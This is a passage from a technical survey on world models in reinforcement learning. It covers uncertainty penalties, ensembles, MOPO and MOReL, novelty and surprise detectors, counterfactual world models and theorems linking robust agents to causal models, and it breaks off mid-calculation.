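The result applies to environments with a finite number of states and actions. It would be of little use for a model like LeWorldModel, which predicts a single point in a continuous space. If that point is even slightly wrong, the true and predicted distributions don't overlap, and δ takes its largest value, 1.

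### Subtracting the uncertainty

A common remedy is to lower a plan's score when the model is unsure about it:

```
score = predicted value − k × estimated uncertainty
```

The table applies this to the earlier example and adds one unfamiliar plan that really is worth 11 and that the model predicts correctly.

| Plan | True value | Predicted value | Uncertainty | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
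| Familiar | 8 | 8 | 0.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Best-looking of the hundred | 5 | 10 | 2 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Good unfamiliar plan | 11 | 11 | 2 | 9.0 | 7.0 |

A multiplier of 1 narrowly fails to prevent the mistake, since 8.0 still beats 7.9. These are average scores, so in repeated trials without the good plan, the agent would choose wrongly about half the time. A multiplier of 2 reduces this to about 3%. But pessimism protects an agent by keeping it close to what it knows, so the agent also rejects the plan worth 11 and settles for 8.

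In this example, any multiplier from about 1.1 to 1.5 would reject the overrated plan and keep the good one, but an engineer couldn't find that range without knowing the plans' true values. In a larger search, no such range exists. With a thousand worthless alternatives, the best-looking one has a predicted value of about 11.5, which is higher than the good plan's. The two plans are equally uncertain, so no multiplier can rank them correctly.

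### Ensembles

The penalty requires an estimate of uncertainty, but a single neural network tends to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, as Zidan and colleagues point out. Many systems therefore use an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks should agree where the data determine the answer, but their predictions may differ elsewhere. Their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to too little data.

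In the one-dimensional version of Push-T, for example, the expert never moved the dot away from the block, but an agent might consider moving it from 3 to 4. Suppose three of five networks have learned to add the action to the position and predict 4, while the other two have learned "one step towards the block" and predict 2. The average prediction of 3.2 is wrong, but the standard deviation of almost 1 indicates that the prediction may be unreliable.

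In PETS, an ensemble method that Zidan and colleagues describe, each network predicts a Gaussian distribution over next states instead of a single next state. This helps separate two kinds of uncertainty. If all the networks predict the same wide distribution, the environment is probably random at that point, and more data won't help. If they predict narrow distributions centered on different next states, more data should help.

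A planner can apply the penalty at every step of a rollout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version in which each network predicts the next state, and the planner lowers the plan's score by a multiple of the variance between the predictions. Every network must run for every candidate plan, so predicting with an ensemble of five takes about five times as much computation as with one network.

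### MOPO and MOReL

Two methods from 2020 made pessimism a standard part of offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Exploiting the model's errors is especially harmful in this setting because the agent never collects the experience that would correct them. Both methods train a policy on the model's simulated experience, but their modified rewards could also guide a planner.

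Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward r at every imagined step:

```
penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)
```

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy provably earns at least as much total reward in the real environment as its total penalised reward in the model.

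The proof requires a very large penalty. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the general version of the theorem sets λ to 99, so an error estimate of 0.01 would cancel almost all of a step's reward. The proof also assumes an error estimate that nobody can check without knowing the true dynamics. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation uses a heuristic based on the variance that the networks predict. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly apply to the system they tested.

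*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stopping rule instead. It classifies a state-action pair as known if the model's error is guaranteed to be at most α, and as unknown otherwise. An imagined rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to an artificial state called HALT, where it stays and receives a large negative reward at every step. In practice, a pair counts as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

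Kidambi and colleagues also prove that the pessimistic model can overrate a policy only by a limited amount. If the model knows the distribution of starting states and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the limit is

```
predicted total ≤ true total + 2γα / (1 − γ)²
```

For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, this allows the model to overrate a policy by about 20 when the highest possible total is 100. A second result limits how far the final policy can fall short of the best possible one. Besides terms for model error and imperfect optimisation, that limit includes 2/(1 − γ) × γ^T, where T is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. If T is 10, the term is 181 out of a possible 200, so the guarantee is almost worthless. If T is 500, the term is only 1.3. MOReL is therefore guaranteed to be near-optimal only if the best policy takes many steps before doing anything unknown.

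Kidambi and colleagues show that in the worst case, any method that learns only from the recordings has nearly the same limit, so a better algorithm could not avoid this problem entirely. In their experiments, MOReL had the best result in 12 of 20 combinations of environment and dataset, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method.

The two rules differ most when an unknown region is small. Suppose a robot must cross two steps of unfamiliar floor to reach a room it knows well. MOReL ends the rollout at the first unfamiliar step, so the policy never learns to cross. MOPO subtracts a penalty for each of the two steps but still counts the rewards in the room, which may make the crossing worthwhile. Yu and colleagues mention this as a potential advantage of MOPO. MOReL's rule is safer if the crossing is dangerous, for example if the unfamiliar floor is actually a stairwell.

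### How newer remedies compare

Recent methods often keep these rules but change the signal that triggers them. For example, *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a rollout when it enters an unreliable region, and shows that this is equivalent to planning in a MOReL-style model. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats MOReL's stopping rule and MOPO's penalty as parts that designers can combine. MOPO can also perform much worse than its theory predicts. According to *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), it often fails to match an expert even when the data include the expert's own recordings.

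Tian and colleagues propose a round-trip check that penalizes plans without relying on disagreement between world models. A small separate network estimates which action would lead from one predicted state to the next, and the check penalizes the plan if this estimate differs from the planned action. In the one-dimensional example, a model that has learned "one step towards the block" predicts that moving right from 3 leads to 2. The network would infer a move to the left, so the check would penalize the plan.

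The world models in these tests predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same state. The researchers therefore compare only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, their network for inferring the sum explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network for inferring the individual actions did no better than guessing the average. This may help explain why an action-checking detector that Alrasheed and colleagues tried on DINO-WM did no better than chance.

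The table compares several remedies on Wall when the agent carries out the plan from a single search.

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy search alone | 39% |
| Actions limited to the training range | 52% |
| Search stopped early | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Round-trip check on individual actions | 64% |
| Round-trip check on sums of five actions | 76% |

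The Wall result is the check's best case. The check reduced success from 67% to 52% for JEPA-WM on Push-T, where the planner had lost few solutions, and from 100% to 92% for DINO-WM on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check to planners that lose few solutions. Replanning from fresh observations also solves much of the problem. In the usual Wall benchmark, where each search ends after ten rounds and the agent can plan again, the planner succeeded 88% of the time without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, however, the check raised success from 70% to 81% even with replanning.

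*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) proposes a test for whether to trust a planner at all. For each fixed action, the test estimates how much better the planner is than always taking that action, then subtracts allowances for model error and limited data. It certifies the world model only if no fixed action then appears to beat the planner by more than a set tolerance. The standard is modest, but the unaided planner in the example of the hundred unfamiliar plans would fail a similar test against the familiar plan.

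More data may not remove the need for such safeguards. In one experiment, *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) increased a model's training set from 25 to 400 episodes. The prediction error fell by more than two-thirds, but the planner's reward showed no statistically significant change.

### A novelty detector in the planner

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, penalise predicted states that look unlike the training data. They add a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, to a planner based on DINO-WM. The autoencoder learns from the same images as the world model, so it should reconstruct familiar latent states well and unfamiliar ones badly. The cost of a plan becomes

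```
cost = distance from final state to goal + w × sum of reconstruction errors along the way
```

The tests of the planner used three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes a pile of small particles, pushes a rope, or moves a cloth. The training sets came from random actions and were deliberately small, with only 100 recordings of five frames each for the cloth. The table shows how far the final arrangement was from the goal, averaged over five scenes per task, so lower numbers are better.

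| Task | w = 0 (DINO-WM) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

With the best weight for each task, the distance fell by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. Choosing the best of four weights makes the improvement look larger than it is, for the same reason that a planner's best-looking plan tends to be overrated. The cloth results also rise and fall as the weight increases, which suggests a lot of noise. Still, every weight improved on DINO-WM for the rope and the cloth.

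Jing and Boularias acknowledge that their method is biased against unseen states. If the goal itself is unfamiliar, the method's penalty pushes the agent away from it. Their experiments tested planning with little data, not performance in a new kind of situation, so they don't show that the method makes agents more robust.

Tian and colleagues found that novelty scores did little to identify failed plans. The best score they tried had an AUROC of 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube, where 0.5 is chance. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted end states as close to the training data as real images are. A planner searches for predictions that resemble the goal, so if the goal resembles the training data, the prediction it finds will too. Hansen and Wang's warning signals are also computed from predicted rollouts, so a search may make them less informative in the same way.

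The two findings are compatible, because a penalty can help by improving the ranking of candidate plans even if it misses some bad ones. Jing and Boularias's models also had very little training data, so their errors may have produced visibly strange states. The detector can't help when the model predicts an ordinary-looking state that won't occur.

### Rejecting surprising observations

The methods so far make an agent rely less on its model when a prediction looks unreliable, whereas WISER makes it rely less on its observations. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues designed WISER for failing sensors, such as a camera blinded by glare (*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, 2026). If the agent encodes a corrupted image, the error enters its latent state and affects later decisions.

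Before each observation, a DreamerV3 model predicts a distribution over the next latent state. It then uses the observation to compute a second distribution. WISER measures surprise as the difference between the two (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). When the agent has several sensors, WISER measures each sensor's surprise separately, then looks for a subset that gives a less surprising result. The model trains with randomly missing sensors so that it can work with whichever remain.

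With a single camera, the agent can't switch to another view, so WISER measures how badly the model reconstructs the image and compares this error with the errors under normal conditions. If the error exceeds the normal average by five standard deviations, WISER tries to remove the noise and checks again. If the error is still too high, the agent ignores the image and continues from its own predicted state until an acceptable image arrives.

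Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks with hazards. They report that the single-camera version had the highest scores on a four-lane driving task under every type of corruption. In the tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always worked. They also corrupted 75% of an input video of a robot pouring a drink and applied the method to Cosmos-Predict2.5, a video model. The average quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but it measures properties such as sharpness and smooth motion, so the increase doesn't show that the predicted pouring was more accurate.

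In a 2025 preprint of the same paper, the researchers compared two ways of deciding which images to reject, using either surprise or a classifier they had trained to recognise Gaussian noise. The table shows average driving scores with 75% of the images corrupted.

| Corruption | Trained classifier | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked regions | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
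| Unstable brightness | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier did better on the noise it had learned to recognise and on blocked regions, but much worse on the rest. Surprise gave mediocre scores that were never negative. The scores varied by hundreds of points between runs, so only the largest differences are convincing. Even so, the pattern supports using the world model as a general detector when engineers don't know which fault will occur.

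The WISER project page describes the work as "a focused subset of novelty adaptation" that deals with unreliable observations. But the model can reconstruct an image of an unfamiliar object as badly as one from a broken camera. If an elephant walks onto the road, WISER may therefore reject the image, and the car would then keep driving based on predictions of an empty street. The longer it drives without using camera images, the further those predictions can drift from the real scene.

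The preprint includes a small test of real novelty in Crafter, a survival game. In one scenario, some cows attack the player the way zombies do. The researchers say only that their method appears to show some potential there, and they describe these experiments as outside their main scope.

### When the model is confidently wrong

Every penalty based on uncertainty fails if the model is wrong but its uncertainty estimate is low. If the ensemble's uncertainty for the unfamiliar plans in the worked example were 0.1 instead of 2, then with a multiplier of 2, the unfamiliar plan with the highest predicted score would get 10 − 2 × 0.1 = 9.8 after the penalty, compared with 7.8 for the familiar plan. The agent would choose the unfamiliar plan and get 5, as it would have without any penalty. MOPO's guarantee wouldn't apply, because it assumes the estimate is never smaller than the true error.

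Networks in an ensemble can easily make the same mistake, since they usually have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings. If all five networks in the one-dimensional Push-T example learn the rule "one step towards the block", they all predict 2 and their disagreement is zero. Adding more networks of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error of this kind. In the published training data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal because those data contained the same contradiction. It therefore predicted only half the true change in position for each action, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from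 39% to 82% without any penalty.

The ensemble penalty raised success to 61% even though the networks shared faulty data, so they must have disagreed about some of the bad plans. The round-trip check raised it further, to 76%, because the planned actions often didn't match the predicted movement. But the check works only if bad plans are less consistent with their own predictions than good plans are with theirs.

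A heavier T-shaped block could cause an error that all of these checks miss. If every block in training weighed the same, the networks in an ensemble would make similar predictions about how far a push moves it. The predicted scene would look familiar, so a novelty detector would not flag it. The round-trip network would also recover the right push from the predicted movement, because it was trained on the same light blocks. The agent would discover the error only after pushing the block and seeing it move less than predicted.

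## What a model must know to answer "what if" correctly

Suppose an agent pushes the unexpectedly heavy T, which moves 3 centimetres instead of the predicted 5. The shortfall gives the agent new evidence about the block's weight, which it could use to work out what a different push would have done. Judea Pearl, a pioneer of causal inference, distinguished questions about what would have happened from two easier kinds. A world model can answer both easier kinds perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about what would have happened.

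### Three questions about a boat

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) explains the difference with a boat that chooses a heading while a hidden current pushes it:

```
next position = F(present position, heading, hidden current)
```

In a simplified version, the current carries the boat either 0 or 4 metres downstream, with equal probability. Steering upstream moves the boat 4 metres upstream, and steering straight adds no upstream movement. The skipper can feel the current and steers upstream only when it is strong, so every recorded trip ends level with its starting point.

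| Kind of question | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | On recorded trips where the skipper steered straight, where did the boat land? | 0 m |
| Intervention | If we make the boat steer straight whatever the current, where will it land? | 0 or 4 m downstream, 2 m on average |
| Counterfactual | We made the boat steer straight and it landed 4 m downstream. Where would it have landed if it had steered upstream? | 0 m |

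An ordinary predictor trained on these recordings learns only the association, so it predicts 0 metres for both headings, as if steering made no difference. The recordings contain both headings from the same position, so this isn't a coverage gap like the one found on Push-T. The researchers prove that a predictor learns the correct interventional average if the recorded actions cover the ones in question and depend only on the model's inputs and independent randomness. An autopilot that steers from the model's own camera images, with some random exploration, meets this condition, but a skipper who feels the current doesn't, because his steering also depends on something missing from the model's inputs.

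Answering the counterfactual question takes three steps:

1. **Infer the hidden circumstances.** The boat steered straight and landed 4 metres downstream, so the current was strong.
2. **Change the action.** Replace "straight" with "upstream" and leave everything else as it was.
3. **Predict again.** A strong current carries the boat 4 metres down and steering takes it 4 metres up, so it lands at 0.

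Before the trip, the best forecast for steering upstream would have been 2 metres upstream, the average over both currents.

### Why planning is normally interventional

An agent that simulates its options before acting can't take the first step, because the outcome that would reveal the hidden circumstances hasn't happened yet. When a Push-T planner compares 300 action sequences, it makes interventional predictions, forecasting what each sequence would do under whatever circumstances it might meet. Earlier observations can improve these predictions. After three pushes, for example, the agent may have worked out that the T is heavy, but it still doesn't know what new disturbances might occur during the fourth.

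In the strict sense, a counterfactual is an imagined alternative to an event that has already happened, with the event's hidden circumstances held fixed. Researchers often use the word more loosely for any imagined alternative, as in the CRONOS benchmark.

### Why recordings can't settle the question

*Counterfactual World Models* proves that accuracy alone does not enable a world model to answer counterfactual questions, no matter how large the model is or how much data it receives. The proof relies on the fact that each trip shows the result of only one heading.

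Suppose that the boat's landing point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres downstream, whether it steers left or right. Two rivers could produce these results:

| | Steering left | Steering right, same current |
|---|---|---|
| River A | lands at u | lands at u |
| River B | lands at u | lands at 10 − u |

In River B, a current that is strong on one side is weak on the other. Recordings from the two rivers look identical, because nobody sees both outcomes of the same trip. But if the boat steers left and lands at 9 metres, steering right would have taken it to 9 metres in River A and to 1 metre in River B. Even a perfect fit to the recordings doesn't determine which answer is correct.

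Models that generate random outcomes have the same problem. Such a model draws a random number and turns it into a next state, so one could recover the number behind an observed outcome and reuse it with another action. But training doesn't ensure that the same number stands for the same current under both headings, because one can relabel the numbers separately for each heading without changing any prediction that the recordings could test.

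An engineer therefore has to add either pairs of outcomes that show different actions under the same disturbance, or an assumption about how the hidden disturbance and the action combine. A simulator can produce such pairs by replaying the same current with a different heading, and some experiments can produce them directly.

### Adding the same two metres

*Counterfactual World Models* assumes that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces. Suppose a world model predicts that a boat steering left will land 5 metres downstream, and that one steering right will land 3 metres downstream. The boat steers left and lands at 7 metres, 2 metres further than predicted. The method attributes those 2 metres to the current and adds them to the prediction for steering right:

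```
ẑ(a′) = z_observed + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)
      =     7      +    3     −    5     =  5 metres
```

Here a is the action taken, a′ is the alternative, and μ is the world model's prediction. The method needs two predictions from an ordinary world model and no further training.

The correction is exact if turning right instead of left changes the landing point by the same amount in every current. Let Δ be that change on a particular trip. The world model gives only the average of Δ, so the error is the average minus the trip's actual Δ, and the mean squared error across trips is the variance of Δ.

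To see why this variance is often small, consider a transition that lasts a short time h:

```
new position = old position + h × (effect of heading) + h × (effect of current) + terms of order h²
```

Subtracting the equation for one heading from the equation for the other cancels the effect of the current. Only the terms of order h² still depend on it. They arise because each heading takes the boat to a slightly different place, where the current may differ. The squared error is therefore of order h⁴. The current also moves the boat less when h is small, with a variance of order h², so a fair measure is the fraction of this variance that the correction leaves unexplained:

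```
ρ = variance of Δ ÷ variance of the outcome under a′ = O(h²)
```

Halving a short transition should cut this fraction to about a quarter of its previous value. The researchers also prove that no method with the same information can guarantee a faster rate. If ρ exceeds 1, the correction gives worse results than ignoring the observed outcome.

A further experiment varied the size of the eddies in the current. The end points of the two headings lay one boat length apart. ρ rose from 0.08 with eddies of five boat lengths to 0.49 with eddies of 1.25 boat lengths. How quickly the current changed over time made almost no difference, because every alternative heading meets the current at the same moments.

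### How well the correction worked

The researchers tested the correction in simulators that can replay a disturbance with a different action. They trained world models on frozen image features, without counterfactual examples. The table shows the range of R² (the share of variance explained) across four simulators: a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching robot arm and a liquid-transport task. A negative R² means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

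| Basis of the answer | R² |
|---|---|
| World model alone | 38–46% |
| True simulator, averaged over possible disturbances | 49–51% |
| Observed outcome, copied unchanged | 7–44% |
| World model plus the correction from a different event | −15 to 6% |
| World model plus the correction from the same event | 86–96% |

In the second row, even perfect knowledge of the physics explained only about half of the variance, because the rest depended on a disturbance that could be inferred only from the outcome. The researchers had set the disturbances to account for that much of the variance, so the gain would be smaller where disturbances account for less. They also applied the correction to physical quantities, such as joint angles, which required a separate network trained on the true values. Correcting the image features directly gave 73–94%. On a fifth simulator, an underwater vehicle, the method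 needed sixteen times as much data to reach 90–94%.

The additive correction fails for the heavy T because its weight reduces the effect of every push rather than adding a separate force. The model predicted that the T would move 5 centimetres and it moved 3, so the correction is −2. If there had been no push, the model correctly predicts that the T would have moved 0 centimetres, but applying the correction changes this to 2 centimetres towards the agent.

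The researchers tested a similar fault, a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command. Correcting the image features gave an R² of 6–11%, while the world model alone reached 41–42%. They report three other causes of failure:

- **Contact.** On Push-T, a small disturbance can decide whether the pusher touches the block at all. Even with exact average predictions from the simulator, the correction gave an R² between −44% and 6% for the block's velocities, compared with 20–39% without it.
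- **Folded coordinates.** The cosine of a vehicle's pitch is the same whether its nose points up or down by a given angle, so it hides the direction in which a disturbance pushed. With the cosine, ρ was 1.67, while with the sine it was 0.
- **Raw pixels.** Adding and subtracting images leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it (ρ = 2.13).

Ordinary recordings can reveal some of these failures. For example, a worn motor makes outcomes more variable when commands are larger. But recordings can't show that the correction is safe, because Rivers A and B look the same in every recording even though ρ is 0 in one and 4 in the other.

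### When hindsight helps with the next decision

Knowing that steering right would have been better helps on the next trip only if the current is still there. The researchers tested this by having a planner observe one outcome and then choose the action that would have reached a given goal in the same event. They scored the choice by replaying the event. The planner with the corrected model succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that used the true simulator without observing the outcome.

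A real agent usually can't replay an event, so a second test had the planner continue for three steps. When the same fault lasted for the whole episode, reusing the correction raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When a new disturbance occurred at every step, reusing it changed success by between −4 and +6 percentage points. With no disturbance, the correction lowered success by 4 to 15 points, presumably because the planner mistook the model's own errors for a disturbance.

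None of these experiments tested a new situation in the sense used so far. The researchers trained a separate world model for each type of disturbance, so each model had already seen the type it was tested on. The same arithmetic might help a drone that trained indoors and now flies in a steady wind, because the wind would persist and add its own force. A heavier load would also persist, but it would change how strongly the drone responds to each command, so adding a constant could make the predictions worse.

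### Separating good decisions from good luck

Hindsight can also help during training, even if the particular circumstances never return. An agent that learns by trial and error has to work out whether a high reward came from a good action or from luck. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, use counterfactuals for this purpose. Their starting point is a standard learning rule called REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to

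```
G − b
```

where G is the total reward that followed the action and b is a baseline for comparison. A common baseline is the average reward of several other attempts from the same state. Each of those attempts has its own luck. In Kim and colleagues' method, REINFORCE Look Back, the other attempts are counterfactual versions of the same event, with different actions but the same luck.

Suppose luck adds or subtracts 10 points, and the better of two actions adds 1. If the agent tries each action once, with independent luck, the better action's score minus the other's is 21, 1 or −19. The average difference is 1, but it takes many attempts to see that. If both attempts have the same luck, the difference is 1 every time.

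Kim and colleagues prove that the problem of Rivers A and B doesn't undermine this method. The learning rule remains correct on average as long as the baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent took. A counterfactual model that pairs outcomes wrongly can still meet this condition if it gives the right probabilities for each action. Wrong pairs only make the luck cancel less completely. Kim and colleagues also show that the method is less noisy than independent attempts if the spread due to luck is large enough compared with the interaction between luck and action. With four attempts per comparison, a ratio of about 3.8 is enough.

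Counterfactuals can also be easier to learn than forecasts. In one of the experiments, each of several agents received a number and had to choose that number, and all shared a penalty equal to the sum of their squared errors. If the total penalty is 30 and one agent was off by 3, the others contributed 21, so the penalty would have been 22 if that agent had been off by 1. An ordinary world model would instead have to predict the other agents' errors. In this task, and in a simpler one with random noise, counterfactual models became easier to learn than ordinary ones as the environment grew more complex or noisy, and they led to better policies.

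The third experiment used the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, in which the player jumps over or ducks under obstacles. The researchers trained a world model on ordinary play and reused the random noise behind each observed frame to generate the alternative. The table shows the average and variation across fifteen training runs.

| Comparison attempts | Collisions per 100 obstacles | Survival time |
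|---|---|---|
| Independent, in the real game | 7.3 ± 14.2 | 104 ± 29 |
| Same luck, in the real game | 3.3 ± 0.4 | 114 ± 8 |
| Independent, imagined | 7.9 ± 14.1 | 98 ± 28 |
| Same luck, imagined | 3.8 ± 1.2 | 109 ± 19 |

The variation in the rows with independent attempts is about twice the average collision rate, which suggests a few runs went very badly. Shared luck may therefore help here mainly by making training fail less often, rather than by making the player from a successful run much better.

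Kim and colleagues didn't test the trained policies in a changed environment. Their theory limits the error when the policy reaches situations that were rare in the model's training data. If a situation is κ times as likely under the policy as in that data, the limit grows with √κ. For a situation absent from the training data, κ is infinite, so the limit guarantees nothing.

### Telling apart futures that look the same

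*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "counterfactual" for a different training method. Its model compares several action sequences from the same starting point, none of which needs to have happened, so its predictions are interventional. The method addresses a problem for agents that see only part of their surroundings. In a maze with identical-looking corridors, turning left and turning right may lead to nearly identical images but different places. A model trained to predict images can then represent both futures in almost the same way, so a planner can't choose between them.

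During training, Zhou and Zhang label each imagined future with its true outcome, such as the maze cell the agent would reach. An additional loss pulls together the representations of futures with the same outcome and pushes apart those with different outcomes. The most useful examples were pairs that looked alike but ended differently. Success in the maze was 78.9% with the full method, 69.1% without such pairs, and 67.3% with the best competing world model. On a task with hidden objects, success rose from 65.1% to 74.6%.

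The true outcomes came from the simulator, and the competing models didn't receive them. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they haven't tested how much of the gain comes from this extra information. A fairer comparison would give a competing model the same outcomes.

Zhou and Zhang then tested the same trained models in mazes with even more look-alike corridors, a change that mostly affects appearance. Their model's success rate fell to 66% and the best competitor's to 55%. The lead was 11.6 percentage points in the familiar maze and 11.0 in the hardest one, so the new objective's robustness gain was −0.6 points. Both agents plan with a world model, so this figure measures the effect of the training objective, not of simulation. The objective improved performance in familiar and unfamiliar mazes but didn't reduce the drop between them. Zhou and Zhang say their method doesn't solve distribution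 shift.

### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

The methods so far start with a world model and try to improve decisions. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, work in the opposite direction. They start with an agent that already copes with change and prove that it must have learned a causal model, meaning a model of which variables influence which others, and how strongly. Their argument has five premises:

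1. **The environment consists of variables linked by cause and effect.** Each variable has a finite number of values, and the list includes every common cause, whether or not the agent can observe it.
2. **The agent's decision doesn't change the environment.** It affects only the agent's score, as when a doctor classifies patients by risk.
3. **The best decision depends on the state of the environment.** Otherwise, the agent could succeed without knowing anything about it.
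4. **The agent knows what has changed.** For example, someone tells the doctor that patients on a new ward have received a particular drug.
5. **The agent does nearly as well as possible after every local change, and every random mixture of such changes.** A local change alters one variable without reference to the others, for example by fixing it at some value.

From these premises, they show that the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the score. If the decisions are optimal, the model is exact, except in some finely tuned environments. If they fall slightly short of optimal, the model's error is proportional to the shortfall.

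The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a doctor must label patients "ill" or "healthy" without examining them and scores a point for each correct label. The best label is "ill" whenever more than half of the patients are ill. We now tell the doctor that a treatment has already cured a random share q of the ward. If the doctor switches to "healthy" when q passes 37.5%, the share of ill patients at that point must be one half:

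```
(1 − 0.375) × p = 0.5,   so p = 0.8
```

The doctor's behaviour shows that 80% of patients are ill without the treatment. Repeating the procedure while changing other variables, such as exposure to an infection, shows how those variables affect the illness.

The fourth premise is less restrictive than it looks. An agent that copes with changes it doesn't know about would also cope if someone told it about them, since it could ignore the information. Coping with unannounced changes therefore requires at least the knowledge needed to cope with announced ones.

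The second premise excludes most of the agents discussed here, because pushing the T changes where the T is. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such agents, since the premise mainly simplifies the proofs. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that addresses this case.

The fifth premise is the hardest to meet because no practical agent copes with every possible change to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to need only part of the causal model. The premise also leaves out some kinds of novelty because, as they note, adding a new variable to the environment isn't naturally a local change. An elephant on a road that has only ever had cars and pedestrians may be an example.

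### An agent with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two available actions, and that the agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other. The agent receives goals of up to n steps, such as "reach the workshop, then the store, then the exit". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

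They prove that anyone who can observe how this agent responds to different goals can estimate the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most

```
√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The proof again relies on the agent's choices. The agent gets a goal it can meet in either of two incompatible ways, and its choice indicates which is more likely to succeed. For example, the agent could choose between aiming for an action to work at most 60 times in 100 attempts and aiming for it to work more than 60 times. Varying that threshold until the agent switches gives an estimate of how often the action works.

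Suppose an agent achieves at least half of the best possible success rate and a transition has a probability of 0.5. Limiting the error to 0.1 then requires goals with 101 steps, and limiting it to 0.01 requires 10,001. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, goals with 101 steps allow an error of about 0.006, which is about six times the probability. Such an agent could know almost nothing about rare events, which may be the ones that matter most in an unfamiliar situation.

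The theorem depends on the agent planning several steps ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its behaviour revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In a small experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to the conditions in its title and to less general agents.

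### Why having a model doesn't make an agent robust

Both theorems imply that an agent with a certain ability must have a model, but they don't imply that having a model gives an agent that ability. For instance, the predictor that always forecasts the expert's next move on Push-T is a learned world model, but it doesn't make a planner robust.

Richens and Everitt also prove a result in the other direction. If a causal model includes all the common causes and its probabilities are off by at most a small ε, an agent can use it to make decisions that fall short of the optimum only in proportion to ε. But the model must be accurate about every mechanism, and the agent must know what has changed. The fourth premise limits the result here because the agent with the heavy T doesn't know that the weight has changed, so it can't adjust correctly even if its model of pushing is otherwise perfect.

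Richens and colleagues note that an agent may have learned how its environment works and still fail at its goals because of errors in planning. Their theorem establishes that a capable agent's behaviour encodes a model, but not that the agent ever uses that model to simulate anything. A policy that turns each observation straight into an action could satisfy the theorem. The theorems therefore give no direct support to the idea that agents should simulate their options before acting.

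The two theorems also concern different abilities. Suppose an engine's temperature and a warning lamp always change in the same step. To pursue any goal in this environment, an agent needs to know how its actions affect the two together, but not whether the heat turns on the lamp or the reverse. If someone then disconnects the lamp, the agent must know that the heat controls the lamp to realise that the engine can still overheat. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged one. An agent that handles every new goal in a familiar environment may therefore still fail when that environment changes.

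## Whether looking ahead before acting helps in unfamiliar situations

An agent that has a world model can still let its policy choose each action. Simulating alternatives first leads to a better action only if five conditions hold:

1. The policy's usual choice is wrong in this situation.
2. A better action is among the candidates that the agent simulates.
3. The world model ranks the candidates correctly in this situation.
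4. The agent correctly estimates the value of the state in which each rollout stops. Most rollouts stop before the task is over, so the agent has to estimate how well things would go from there.
5. The agent finishes the comparison in time to act on it.

A policy makes more mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so looking ahead has more to correct. But the predictions and value estimates it relies on are also less reliable there, so looking ahead could help or hurt overall.

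### A habit against a noisy comparison

Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and another 0.6, and the policy picks the better one 70% of the time. The agent can instead use a world model to estimate both values and take the action with the higher estimate. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

```
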